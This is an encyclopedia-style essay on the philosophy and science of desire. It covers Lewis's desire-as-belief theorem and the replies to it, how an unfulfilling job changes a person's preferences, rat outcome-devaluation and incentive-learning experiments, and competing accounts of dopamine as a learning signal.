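She could avoid the contradiction by refusing to revise her credences in the standard way, but Lewis thought it much more reasonable to give up the equation. Requiring only that desire and credence be roughly equal, or proportional, does not help because, as Hájek and Pettit point out, new information can drive them far apart in either direction. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi's *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) uses the same assumption about learning to reach the further negative result stated in its title.

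### Whether getting what one wants changes the desire

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject Invariance and interpret desirability as *news value*, which is how much a person would welcome learning that something is true. A tautology is never news, so Jeffrey gave it a value of zero. His formula then implies that the values of *A* and not-*A*, each weighted by its credence, add up to zero.

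Suppose the woman's credence that she has the job is 0.5. The news that she has it would be worth 10, and the news that she hasn't would be worth −10. If a hint from the firm raises her credence to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the good news would be worth only 2 and the bad news −18. Once she is certain she has the job, the good news is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

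Their argument depends on resetting the zero point each time she learns something. If the values of possible worlds stay fixed, the desirability of getting the job depends only on her credences given that she gets it. Learning that she has got it does not change those credences, so a job that was worth 8 is still worth 8. Invariance is therefore false of news value but true of value measured against a fixed standard. Decision theorists disagree about which of these Jeffrey was committed to. Stefánsson's own earlier paper, *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, lists Jeffrey among those who accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

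The fixed standard is a better measure of desire than news value for the dispute over Railton's view. Railton counts the motivation to *sustain* an outcome as part of desiring it, so on his view a lawyer who loves being a partner still desires to be one. If news value measured desire, hers would vanish once she was certain of her promotion, however much she enjoyed the work.

Bradley and Stefánsson also have an objection to the equation that does not depend on Invariance. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have both fallen overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob, and you want both saved about twice as much as you want either one saved. If your credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.9, the equation requires a credence of about 1.8 that saving both would be good, which is impossible. To avoid this, you would have to be less than half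 sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, your credence that saving any particular one would be good could be no higher than one in six.

The example shows the difference between how sure someone is that a thing is good and how good she thinks it is. The equation measures desire only by how sure she is, but desire seems to depend on both.

### Repairing the equation

In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), Huw Price proposed a conditional version, in which the strength of a desire for *A* equals the credence that *A* is good *given A*. In the job example, this credence is 1/2 both before and after the friend's tip, so the contradiction does not arise. Jeffrey's formula also yields the conditional version if getting the job is worth 1 when it is good for her and 0 when it is not.

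Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's response as an argument that Price's equation can be rewritten so that everyone's desires depend on their credence in one proposition, that something objectively good happens. Rational people who started with the same credences and had the same evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis had been looking for a version of the opposing view that did not require this. Campbell replies that the proposition could be different for each person. This keeps the equation and allows people's desires to differ, but the proposition then has to be chosen to suit each person's desires, and it is no longer clear that believing it explains why she has them.

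In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaced credence in goodness with *expected* goodness. On his formula, how much someone should want *A* is the sum of the possible degrees of goodness, each multiplied by her credence that the world is that good, given *A*. This handles the case of Ann and Bob, since you can be nearly certain that saving one is good to degree 1 and saving both to degree 2. But Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula is just Jeffrey's, with the possible worlds sorted by value. Broome held that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. A Humean can say that people's desires determine how good a world is, and an opponent can deny this. His version therefore avoids Lewis's theorem, but it does not help decide whether desires depend on beliefs about the good or the other way round.

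Even this version may fail. Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson also have to adjust it, because learning *A* changes the news value of *A* but not expected goodness given *A*. They let the set of worlds that count as good to a given degree change as the person learns. Only someone who measures desire by news value needs this adjustment.

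Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" itself depend on the person's state of mind. Lewis assumed that *A*° was the same proposition before and after the friend's tip. If it can change, "the job is good for her" might pick out a new proposition that has a credence of 1/2 both outright and given that she gets the job. Lewis thought this too easy a victory, since for any degree of desire we can usually find some proposition that has a matching credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics give a principled reason for the change:

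- G. E. Moore described a view on which calling something good means that the speaker approves of it. What makes the statement true then changes with her attitudes.
- On some views of right action, the right option is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences. Which option that is can change whenever she learns something.

The usual objection to the first view is that it makes disagreement impossible. If one person calls a plan good and another denies it, each is only reporting an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and so have something to discuss. A more serious problem is that the belief that a plan is good becomes a belief about the believer's own approval. She would have that belief because she approves of the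 plan, so it could hardly be what made her approve. The second view avoids this problem, but it covers only options open to an agent, not everything people want.

Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict what people can learn. They split each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and set the world's credence to the product of the two parts' credences. This makes facts and values independent, and they stay independent when someone learns a purely factual proposition. The friend's tip was not purely factual, because it linked getting the job to whether the job would be good. If such propositions are excluded, the equation and Invariance can both hold.

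The restriction is a problem for anyone who thinks that people learn what to want. If no fact is evidence about value, then nothing that happens to the lawyer at work can change how good she believes partnership to be or, by the equation, how much she desires it. Bradley and List do not claim that the separation always holds. They also think the equation is most plausible when applied only to complete descriptions of the facts, which would allow her desire for partnership to change as she discovers what it involves.

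Campbell defends Lewis's original equation. He argues that if it is true, the credence that *A* is good must equal the credence that something good happens, given *A*. Learning *A* does not change a credence that already supposes *A*, so he concludes that *A* and *A*° will always be independent, and that Lewis was wrong to treat them as two propositions that new information could make dependent. But the figures in the table hold for any two propositions that start out independent with credences of 1/2. Lewis had also proved, in work on conditionals, that no single proposition can always have a credence equal to a given conditional credence. Wolfgang Schwarz derives a similar equation for an imaginary man, Frederick, who wants only that the world be as it ought to be, and notes that Lewis's result applies. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from Lewis's, and that philosophers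 dispute the earlier proof. This is a fair criticism of Lewis's presentation, but the different argument would still count against the equation.

### What the theorem leaves alone

Lewis refuted the claim that the strength of a desire is measured by the strength of a belief. Gregory can identify desires with beliefs about reasons without accepting that claim. Someone can be certain that she has a slight reason to eat a biscuit. If the strength of her desire depends on how weighty she takes the reason to be, her desire is weak although her credence is 1. When she is unsure how weighty the reason is, Gregory can use an average of the weights she thinks it might have, as Broome does. Gregory would still have to explain why the average counts as one belief, but Lewis's result does not rule out such an explanation.

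The theorem also does not rule out Railton's compound states. In these states, favour regulates an expectation, which is a quantity like Broome's expected goodness rather than a credence that something is good. Favour can lag behind belief, and Lewis's proof applies only to people whose credences and desires are perfectly coordinated.

The equation would not threaten the Humean theory even if it were true. Bradley and Stefánsson interpret it as a requirement of rationality, which Smith's version of the theory can accept. A belief and a desire could be equal in strength in every rational person and still be two distinct states. The theorem therefore gives little support to either side of the dispute about whether a desire contains an evaluation of its own.

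### The disappointed lawyer with fixed preferences

Jeffrey's theory can describe the lawyer's change of heart without assuming that her basic preferences changed. Suppose a satisfying partnership is worth 10 to her, an unsatisfying one 0, and a teaching post 6. When she joins the firm, her credence that partnership would satisfy her is 0.9, so partnership has a desirability of 9 and she prefers it to teaching.

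She then makes partner and has two dull months. Suppose that a dull month is six times as likely if partnership does not satisfy her as if it does, and that each month is separate evidence. Her odds that partnership satisfies her start at 9 to 1. Each dull month divides them by six, so they fall to 3 to 2 and then to 1 to 4. Her credence therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.2, and the desirability of partnership falls from 9 to 6 and then to 2. After one month she is indifferent between partnership and teaching, and after two she would rather teach, although she still values partnership that satisfies her at 10, partnership that does not at 0, and teaching at 6.

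The simple rule for correcting expectations that illustrated Railton's view needed a learning rate but gave no way to determine it. This account has the advantage that her earlier credence and the strength of the evidence determine how far her desire should fall. However, the calculation assumes that she had already given values to the outcomes "satisfying" and "unsatisfying".

### Preferences that change

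Richard Bradley has extended Jeffrey's theory to cover changes in desire that do not come from new information. In his models, a person can revise some of her desirabilities directly, much as she can revise a credence, and the rest of her attitudes then adjust to fit. The lawyer might have known all along that a partner at her firm spends long hours alone on large deals. She used to value that life at 9 and now values it at 2, though her credences about the job have not changed.

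These models describe how a change in one preference spreads to others, but consistency alone does not make her later valuation of 2 more accurate than her earlier 9. The same mathematics would apply if she had gone from 2 to 9. Railton needs more than consistency, because he thinks her first valuation was a mistake that experience corrected.

Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, model the revision of desires on the logic of belief revision, but adding a desire has the opposite effect to adding a belief. Someone who believes two things believes that both are true, so adding beliefs leaves fewer possibilities open. In the paper, desiring something means finding it satisfactory. Someone who desires coffee and also desires tea would be happy with either, so adding desires means more outcomes would please them. The person desires "coffee or tea"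 only as much as the drink they like less. If the strength of desire is 0.8 for coffee and 0.4 for tea, it is 0.4 for "coffee or tea", whereas Jeffrey's average would be 0.6 if both were equally likely.

Dubois and his co-authors give a tautology a strength of zero, since someone who found every possible outcome satisfactory would have no particular desires. "Coffee or no coffee" is a tautology, so at least one of its two halves must also have a strength of zero. A person who comes to want something whose opposite she already wants therefore has to give up one of the two desires. She revises her desires because they conflict, not because an outcome disappointed her. They say that thirst or the belief that the day is sunny can produce a new desire, but neither involves finding out that something one wanted was not worth having.

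They also distinguish a change of desire from a change of plan. A woman who likes sushi sets out for a restaurant, hears that the fish may not be fresh, and orders something else. She has changed her plan but still likes sushi. A defender of fixed preferences would say that the lawyer too has changed plans and still has the same desire for a satisfying life.

Their logic is awkward as an account of ordinary desire because it implies that anyone who desires a holiday must desire a holiday in bad weather at least as much, since a holiday in bad weather is a holiday. Van Rooy rejects another analysis with a similar implication because people plainly want a holiday but not a holiday in bad weather. The logic fits better if it covers only things that a person would enjoy in every form they might take, but few things that people want, and certainly not partnership in a law firm, are like that.

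### Telling the two descriptions apart

The lawyer leaves for the teaching post whether her credence has fallen or her preferences have changed, so her leaving doesn't show which happened. According to Schwarz's *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, philosophers often suggest that odd beliefs can always be offset by equally odd desires to produce the same choices, and Lewis offered what looks like a proof. But *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* presents a theorem showing that a person's choices among *conditional options* determine both her beliefs and her desires, if she meets the theory's standards of rationality.

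A conditional option gives a person one thing if some condition holds and another if it does not. Before the lawyer joins the firm, someone could offer her a contract that moves her to the teaching post if partnership turns out to be solitary work. If she accepts because she dislikes solitary work, she already preferred teaching to a solitary partnership, and in her two months as a partner she has learned only which kind of partnership she has. If she refuses, but later leaves because the work is solitary, her preference between those two outcomes has reversed.

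We have to compare what she wanted at the start, supposing that the work was solitary, with what she wants later. These can differ because, as *Conditional desirability* explains, a conditional attitude is part of what a person thinks now, not the attitude she would acquire if she learned that the condition held. It would also help to ask her for bets on the hours and on how much time partners spend alone. If she offers the same odds before and after, her beliefs about those features of the job have not changed.

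A defender of fixed preferences can reasonably answer that the outcomes were not the same, because she expected to enjoy solitary work when she refused the contract and has since found that it bores her. A second contract that moves her to teaching if partnership is solitary *and* bores her would test this reply. If she would have signed it, her preference for work she enjoys may never have changed. If she would have refused it because she wanted to be a partner even if it bored her, and two months later she no longer wants that, then she has changed a preference that did not depend on any belief about her enjoyment.

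The defender could still say that she didn't know what being that bored would be like. But if every reversal shows that the person had not fully grasped one of the outcomes, no choice could count as a change in her basic preferences. The claim that they are fixed would then predict nothing about what she does.

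## Animal experiments on whether action depends on belief and desire

Experimenters can't offer a rat a conditional contract, so they have to infer what it believes and wants from its behaviour. Bennett (1991), like Stalnaker, holds in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can't infer either one from behaviour without knowing the other. Experimenters get round this problem by changing how attractive a food is without changing what the animal knows about getting it.

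### Two criteria for intentional action

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that it meets two criteria:

- *The belief criterion*: the action depends on a belief that it produces a certain outcome.
- *The desire criterion*: the action depends on a desire for that outcome.

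The belief and the desire must also interact rationally, so that the action makes sense in view of what they are about.

This standard is deliberately demanding. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, remark that it is tempting to explain even sunflowers turning toward the light by beliefs and desires. An animal's success in its natural surroundings doesn't show that it acts on beliefs and desires either, since it may have evolved reflexes that suit those surroundings. Experimenters therefore need artificial situations in which a reflex and a belief would lead to different behaviour.

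Walking toward food can fail the belief criterion, even though it looks like an obvious case of acting on a belief. Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl moved away from chicks when they walked toward it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept approaching the bowl and got the food only about 30 per cent of the time. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that this occasional success might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

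Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon. The bird had learned that food followed a small visual stimulus, and it pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. After that, each peck cancelled the food. The pecking died away because the stimulus no longer signalled food. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, that food started it pecking again. The pigeon may have learned that the stimulus signals food, but its pecking did not depend on a belief about what pecking achieves.

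### Spoiling a food

Rats that press a lever for food do better. The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, which makes a reward unattractive and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the first study to do this by inducing an aversion, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981:

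1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. In one group, the experimenters paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In the other group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate less of the pellets than the second.
3. Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats with the aversion pressed less.

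The test works only because the lever no longer delivered pellets. If it had, a rat with the aversion could have pressed as usual, found the pellet disgusting, and pressed less as a result, without knowing in advance what the lever produced. Without pellets, to press less, the rats had to combine what they had learned on separate occasions, namely that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are nasty.

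Some evidence also suggests that the two kinds of test make different demands on a rat. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to a part of the brain that processes taste learned to press a lever normally. Letting them eat their fill of a food affected their pressing less than usual, but only when the lever delivered nothing. The damage seems to have impaired their memory of the food's value and not their reaction to the food itself.

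A drop in pressing does not by itself satisfy the belief criterion, because the rats might only have come to dislike the box where they used to get the pellets. As *Actions and Habits* (2018) explains, the effect must also depend on the relation between the action and its outcome. Experimenters usually check this by giving each rat two actions that earn different foods and then spoiling one of the foods.

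In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained 24 rats to press two levers, presented alternately. One lever earned food pellets and the other a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. After 15 sessions, the experimenters withdrew the levers and gave each rat the two foods on alternate days. They injected lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after one food and harmless saline after the other, and varied which food they spoiled. In a later test without food, the 12 rats that had earned rewards at a slow rate pressed the lever for the spoiled food less than the other lever. General malaise or a dislike of the box would have reduced pressing on both levers equally. The 12 rats that had earned rewards at a fast rate behaved differently, which bears on how habits form.

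Even this design leaves a gap, because each lever was also a signal for its own food, and animals can lose interest in a signal when the food it stands for loses its value. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, rats approached a lever that signalled food but did not produce it. After long training, they responded to the lever less when they had already eaten their fill of that food. A stricter design uses a single lever that the rat can push one way for one food and the other way for another. The sight of the lever signals both foods equally, so it cannot explain why the rat avoids pushing in one direction.

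### Learning what a food is worth

Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that a rat that knows how to get food often doesn't work harder for it as soon as it is hungry. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) reports that he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, made them hungry, and tested them without reward. Hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press when hungry pressed less when full only if they had eaten the food while full. Psychologists call this process *incentive learning*.

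Lopez and Paredes-Olay then did a similar experiment with thirst. They let some rats drink a flavoured solution when thirsty and others when not, and trained them all to press a lever for it when they were not thirsty. For the unrewarded test, they made half of each set thirsty, which gave four groups of seven:

| State when they drank the solution | State at the test | Pressing without reward |
|---|---|---|
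| Thirsty | Thirsty | Higher than in the other groups |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | No higher than in rats that were not thirsty |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | Low |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | Low |

The second group was thirsty and knew how to get a drink, but did not work harder for it. Weakness cannot explain this, because once the lever delivered the solution again, these rats pressed about as much as the other thirsty group. They had lacked the experience of drinking the solution when thirsty.

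Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar findings for drug states, warmth and sex. They propose that when a hungry rat eats, its emotional response to the food sets the value that guides its later actions to get that food. On this account, hunger does not directly change that value, but it can act directly on habits and on responses to signals. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a similar effect in salt-deprived rats, which are drawn to a cue for salt before they have tasted any in that state.

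These findings support Railton's distinction between drives and desires. Depriving a rat of food changes its drive within hours, but its desire for a particular food may change only after it has eaten some while hungry. The findings are also the most direct behavioural evidence that experience corrects desires. In Balleine's experiment, the hungry rats had all learned the same thing about the lever, but those that had found out what the food was like when they were hungry worked harder for it.

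### Whether the rat has only learned a fact

A defender of the standard model can answer that the rat always wanted the same thing and has learned a fact about the food. How convincing this answer is depends on which fact the rat is supposed to have learned.

In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson tested whether rats in the aversion experiments might have stopped pressing because they now believed that sucrose brings illness. In their experiment, which Balleine and colleagues summarise, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in one session, and the experimenters made them ill either immediately afterwards or after a delay. If a rat needed only to learn that illness follows sucrose, one immediate pairing should have reduced its pressing at the next test, provided the pairing was effective at all. It did so only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before that test. The others kept pressing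 the lever, although they had evidently registered the illness in some way, because they pushed less often at the panel in front of the food tray.

Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single pairing of one food with illness, they worked less for that food, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because Rescorla's rats could reach the food without pushing a panel. Pressing the lever or pulling the chain was therefore the last step before the food, whereas in their own experiments the last step was pushing the panel.

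To test this explanation, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, first for water and then, in a single session, for sucrose. Half the rats became ill straight after the sucrose session and half six hours later. When tested without reward the next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sucrose, and half of them then tasted it again while the rest had water. The rats that tasted the sucrose again performed the first action less than those given water, but the second just as often. So incentive learning seems to matter for actions further from the reward, while the action just before the reward responds more directly to a change in the food's value.

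A better answer for the standard model is that the rat learns how the food *tastes*. The rat has a constant desire for pleasant tastes, on this view, but it has to eat the food to find out that pellets taste better when it is hungry or that sucrose has become disgusting. This would explain why the rat has to taste the food again, and a defender of fixed preferences explains the disappointed lawyer in the same way. None of the experiments excludes this explanation. But it attributes to the rat a desire for pleasure and beliefs about which foods are pleasant in which bodily states, while the criteria require only a desire for the food and a belief about the lever.

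It is also unclear that the rats *corrected* anything. *On the origin of the reward function* describes Balleine's research as showing that animals learn in which states an outcome is desirable. Pellets may really be worth less to a full rat, so a rat that finds them dull when full and delicious when hungry has not discovered that its first valuation was wrong. A hungry rat does make a mistake if it works no harder than a full one for food it now needs. Its need for food is a standard outside its own attitudes, which the lawyer's case lacked. But the new desire is not always better by that standard. In the aversion experiments, the sucrose was harmless and the injection made the rats ill. Their desire responded to misleading evidence, as a belief might have, and ended up further from the truth about sucrose.

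### How actions become habits

Devaluing the food does not always reduce pressing. In the classic finding, rats that have pressed a lever for only a short time stop when the food is devalued, but rats with much longer training keep pressing. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. The usual explanation is that rewards gradually strengthen a direct link between the situation and the movement, so that the sight of the lever produces a press whether or not the rat still wants the food.

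The schedule on which the lever delivers food also matters. If it delivers one pellet for every ten presses, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets two pellets a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times gets four. If instead a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds and the next press delivers it, the rat gets about two pellets a minute at either speed. In a long-standing account that Hu and colleagues discuss, an animal's action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a close correlation between how much it responds and how much food it gets. Making pellets available at timed intervals weakens this correlation. Long practice does too, because a rat that always presses at the same speed never finds out what would happen at another.

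This account helps explain why some rats never seem to form the habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports on rats whose alcohol rewards depended on how many times they pressed a lever. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less when they had already had alcohol, although individual rats varied. Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rats could choose freely between two levers that earned different foods. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, even though time controlled when the food was available.

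Other results are harder to explain by a simple rule that practice makes habits. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two and eight sessions but sensitive after 16, the reverse of the classic order. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, rats were sensitive after one session but rapidly became insensitive, perhaps because the lever's arrival was such a clear cue to press.

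Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the rate of rewards from that of their number. In their first experiment, the fast group of rats could earn a reward about every 15 seconds and received about 1,400 in all, while the slow group could earn one about every 90 seconds and received 470. Only the slow group pressed less for the spoiled food. The fast group did have an aversion to it, because they too pressed less once the levers delivered food again. In the second experiment, the fast group received 470 rewards and the slow group 1,400, and both groups pressed less for the spoiled food. So when rats have two levers, it seems to take many rewards at a high rate to produce a habit. The evidence is not strong, though, because the difference between the two groups' responses to devaluation in the first experiment was not statistically significant.

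Their third experiment suggests that a single action can be partly habitual. Both levers now earned the same pellets, one at a fast rate and one at a slow rate. Devaluation reduced pressing on both levers, and had a larger effect on the fast one. But rats with the aversion still pressed the fast lever more than the slow one, relative to how much they had pressed before. They had stopped eating the pellets altogether by then, so still liking the pellets cannot explain why they kept pressing. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both the goal-directed action and the habit. This fits the proposal in *Actions and Habits* that two systems control behaviour in parallel and that their effects add up.

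If the usual explanation of habits is right, a rat that presses a lever for pellets it refuses to eat is only superficially like Railton's example of a person who craves a drug without enjoying it. On that explanation, the rat's movement does not depend on any representation of the pellets, so the rat is pressing without a desire for them rather than from a desire that has gone wrong.

### What such tests can show without language

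The criteria come from the belief-desire model, so a critic could object that the experiments assume what they are supposed to test. An experimenter who looks only for beliefs about means and desires for ends will not find anything else. *GOALIATH*, which offers a different theory of goal-directed behaviour, says the criteria carry unnecessary theoretical overhead.

The complaint is only partly fair, because an animal can fail the tests. The pigeon failed the belief criterion, and the rats with long training failed the desire criterion while making what looked like the same movement as rats that passed. So the experiments distinguish actions that the model explains from actions that it doesn't, but they don't show that the model gives the best explanation of the actions that pass. When a rat starts to press, the movement may remind it of the pellet, and that memory may revive its disgust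 and stop it. Such a chain of associations could produce the devaluation effect without the rat inferring anything from a belief and a desire.

An animal's failure on a test is also hard to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson accept that when an experimenter tries to change a desire and the behaviour stays the same, either the behaviour is not intentional or the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. In their example, an experimenter makes hungry rats thirsty, expects them to work harder for a sugar solution, and concludes from their unchanged behaviour that they are not acting on a desire. The conclusion would be wrong, because rats that have drunk the solution when thirsty do change their behaviour. Similarly, an experimenter who tries to make a food unappealing may not make it unappealing enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue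 from research on people that weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit.

Some philosophers would say that no experiment could reveal a rat's beliefs, because it has none. Davidson held that only a creature with language can have beliefs. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in one particular setting without the general conceptual abilities that people have. A rat might then reason about levers and pellets but little else. Devaluation can also narrow down what the rat wants. If the rat stops working for devalued pellets but still works for sugar solution, it does not just want food in general. It is much harder to tell whether it wants the pellets for their taste, texture or energy, and the rat itself may not distinguish these.

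The results do rule out one simple account of lever pressing, in which a single state both describes the lever as a source of food and directs the rat to press it, with no separate role for the food's value. Millikan ascribes a similar state to chicks that hear the hen's food call. If such a state controlled the rat's pressing, spoiling the pellets away from the lever would leave the pressing unchanged. The pressing does change, so what the rat has learned about the lever and the value it gives to the pellets must be able to vary separately.

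That result does not require the value to be a desire of the standard kind, which represents nothing as a fact. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe "belief-like" representations, which define which states of the world are most probable, and "desire-like" ones, which define which are most valuable. A desire-like state can be mistaken, as Railton thinks desires can, if it represents how valuable the pellets are, but not if it only sets how hard the rat will work for them. The rat would press less after tasting a spoiled pellet in either case.

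## Brain recordings and clinical cases

If a rat's brain corrects its estimates of what a pellet is worth, something in the brain should register how far off each estimate was. Many neuroscientists think they have found this signal in the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that affects movement, motivation and learning.

### The temporal-difference error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine cells with a learning rule from computer science. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey got juice it had not expected. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came shortly before the juice, the cells responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice did not arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

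The rule is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto devised. It gives each moment a *value*, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. As the learner passes from one moment to the next, it computes an error:

error = reward + γ × value of the next moment − value of the current moment

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to the value of the previous moment, much as in the simple rule that illustrated Railton's view. But here the learner can update before the juice arrives, because a cue that raises the reward it expects also produces an error.

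Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times, one unit of juice follows one step later, and γ is 0.9. The value before the tone is about 0, because the monkey cannot tell when the next tone will come.

| | Error when the tone starts | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning (the tone has a value of 0) | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning (the tone has a value of 1) | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
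| After learning, but no juice comes | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

These errors rise and fall in the same pattern as the activity of the monkeys' cells. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes a stricter test from 2020. According to the equation, a sudden change in value should produce an error even if no reward arrives. The experimenters put mice in a virtual-reality corridor and abruptly moved them closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine rose briefly when the mice were moved closer and fell briefly when they were moved back.

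Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine *causes* learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues stimulated dopamine cells in rats. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts sucrose normally learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the sucrose is no surprise. The experimenters made the rats' dopamine cells fire when the sucrose arrived, as they would if it were a surprise. When the second cue later appeared alone, these rats looked for sucrose more than control rats did.

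Dopamine also affects learning when no reward is involved. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new, neutral cues evoke dopamine in mice, and that this response fades as the cues become familiar. Mice are slower to learn what a familiar cue predicts. By altering the dopamine response while a cue was becoming familiar, the experimenters could improve or impair later learning about it. The equation has no term for novelty, so it does not cover everything that dopamine contributes to learning.

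### A rival account of the same signal

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine reflects something that resembles a reward prediction error in most experiments but is not one. In their model, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. An animal that receives a reward looks back for its cause. It compares how often a cue came before the reward with how often the cue occurs anyway, and treats the cue as a cause if the difference is large enough.

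Researchers ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain where the case that dopamine reflects prediction errors is strongest. In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine reflects prediction errors, the response should have been largest at the start and shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slow to discover that sugar is good. In another test, a cue stopped predicting sugar. The mice soon stopped licking when the cue came on, but it kept triggering dopamine release long afterwards.

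Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every temporal-difference model. Such a model's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states. Nobody can observe this division directly, so a theorist who is free to choose any division can fit almost any result.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, devised a task for which the two accounts predict different results. Thirsty mice learned that an odour predicted water 75 per cent of the time. One group then also received water at other times without warning, while another received the same extra water, but always after a different odour. If one looks back from each delivery of water, the original odour was an equally good candidate for its cause in both groups. But the first group licked much less than before in response to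 that odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the second group, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell only a little.

A temporal-difference model can explain the first group's results. Unannounced water raises the value of the time between trials, so the odour improves the mouse's prospects by less. The model can also explain the second group's results, but only with the right assumptions about how mice represent the time between trials. If it assumes that mice keep perfect time throughout the task, it wrongly predicts a fall in both groups.

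*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published with the experiment, concludes that the experiment reaffirmed the temporal-difference account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two odours as alike because both came before water. If so, every water delivery in the second group still followed "an odour", which would have protected what the mice had learned about the first odour. This is possible, but the experiment does not show that the mice treated the odours as alike.

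In February 2026, Burke, Taylor and colleagues published another kind of evidence for ANCCR in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained mice to expect sugar after a tone. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 pairings on average to learn this, whereas mice that waited about ten minutes needed nine, so both groups learned in about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 pairings in the first group and four in the second. ANCCR predicts that learning per reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards, because it updates the association only at rewards, and by more when they are further apart. The temporal-difference models that the team tested did not reproduce this relationship, though other versions might. The relationship held for waits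 of between 30 seconds and ten minutes, but not for waits of an hour.

Neither account explains all the results. According to The Transmitter, ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a missing reward was likely than when it was unlikely. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) propose a third account, in which dopamine reflects how much information a cue provides about when the reward will come.

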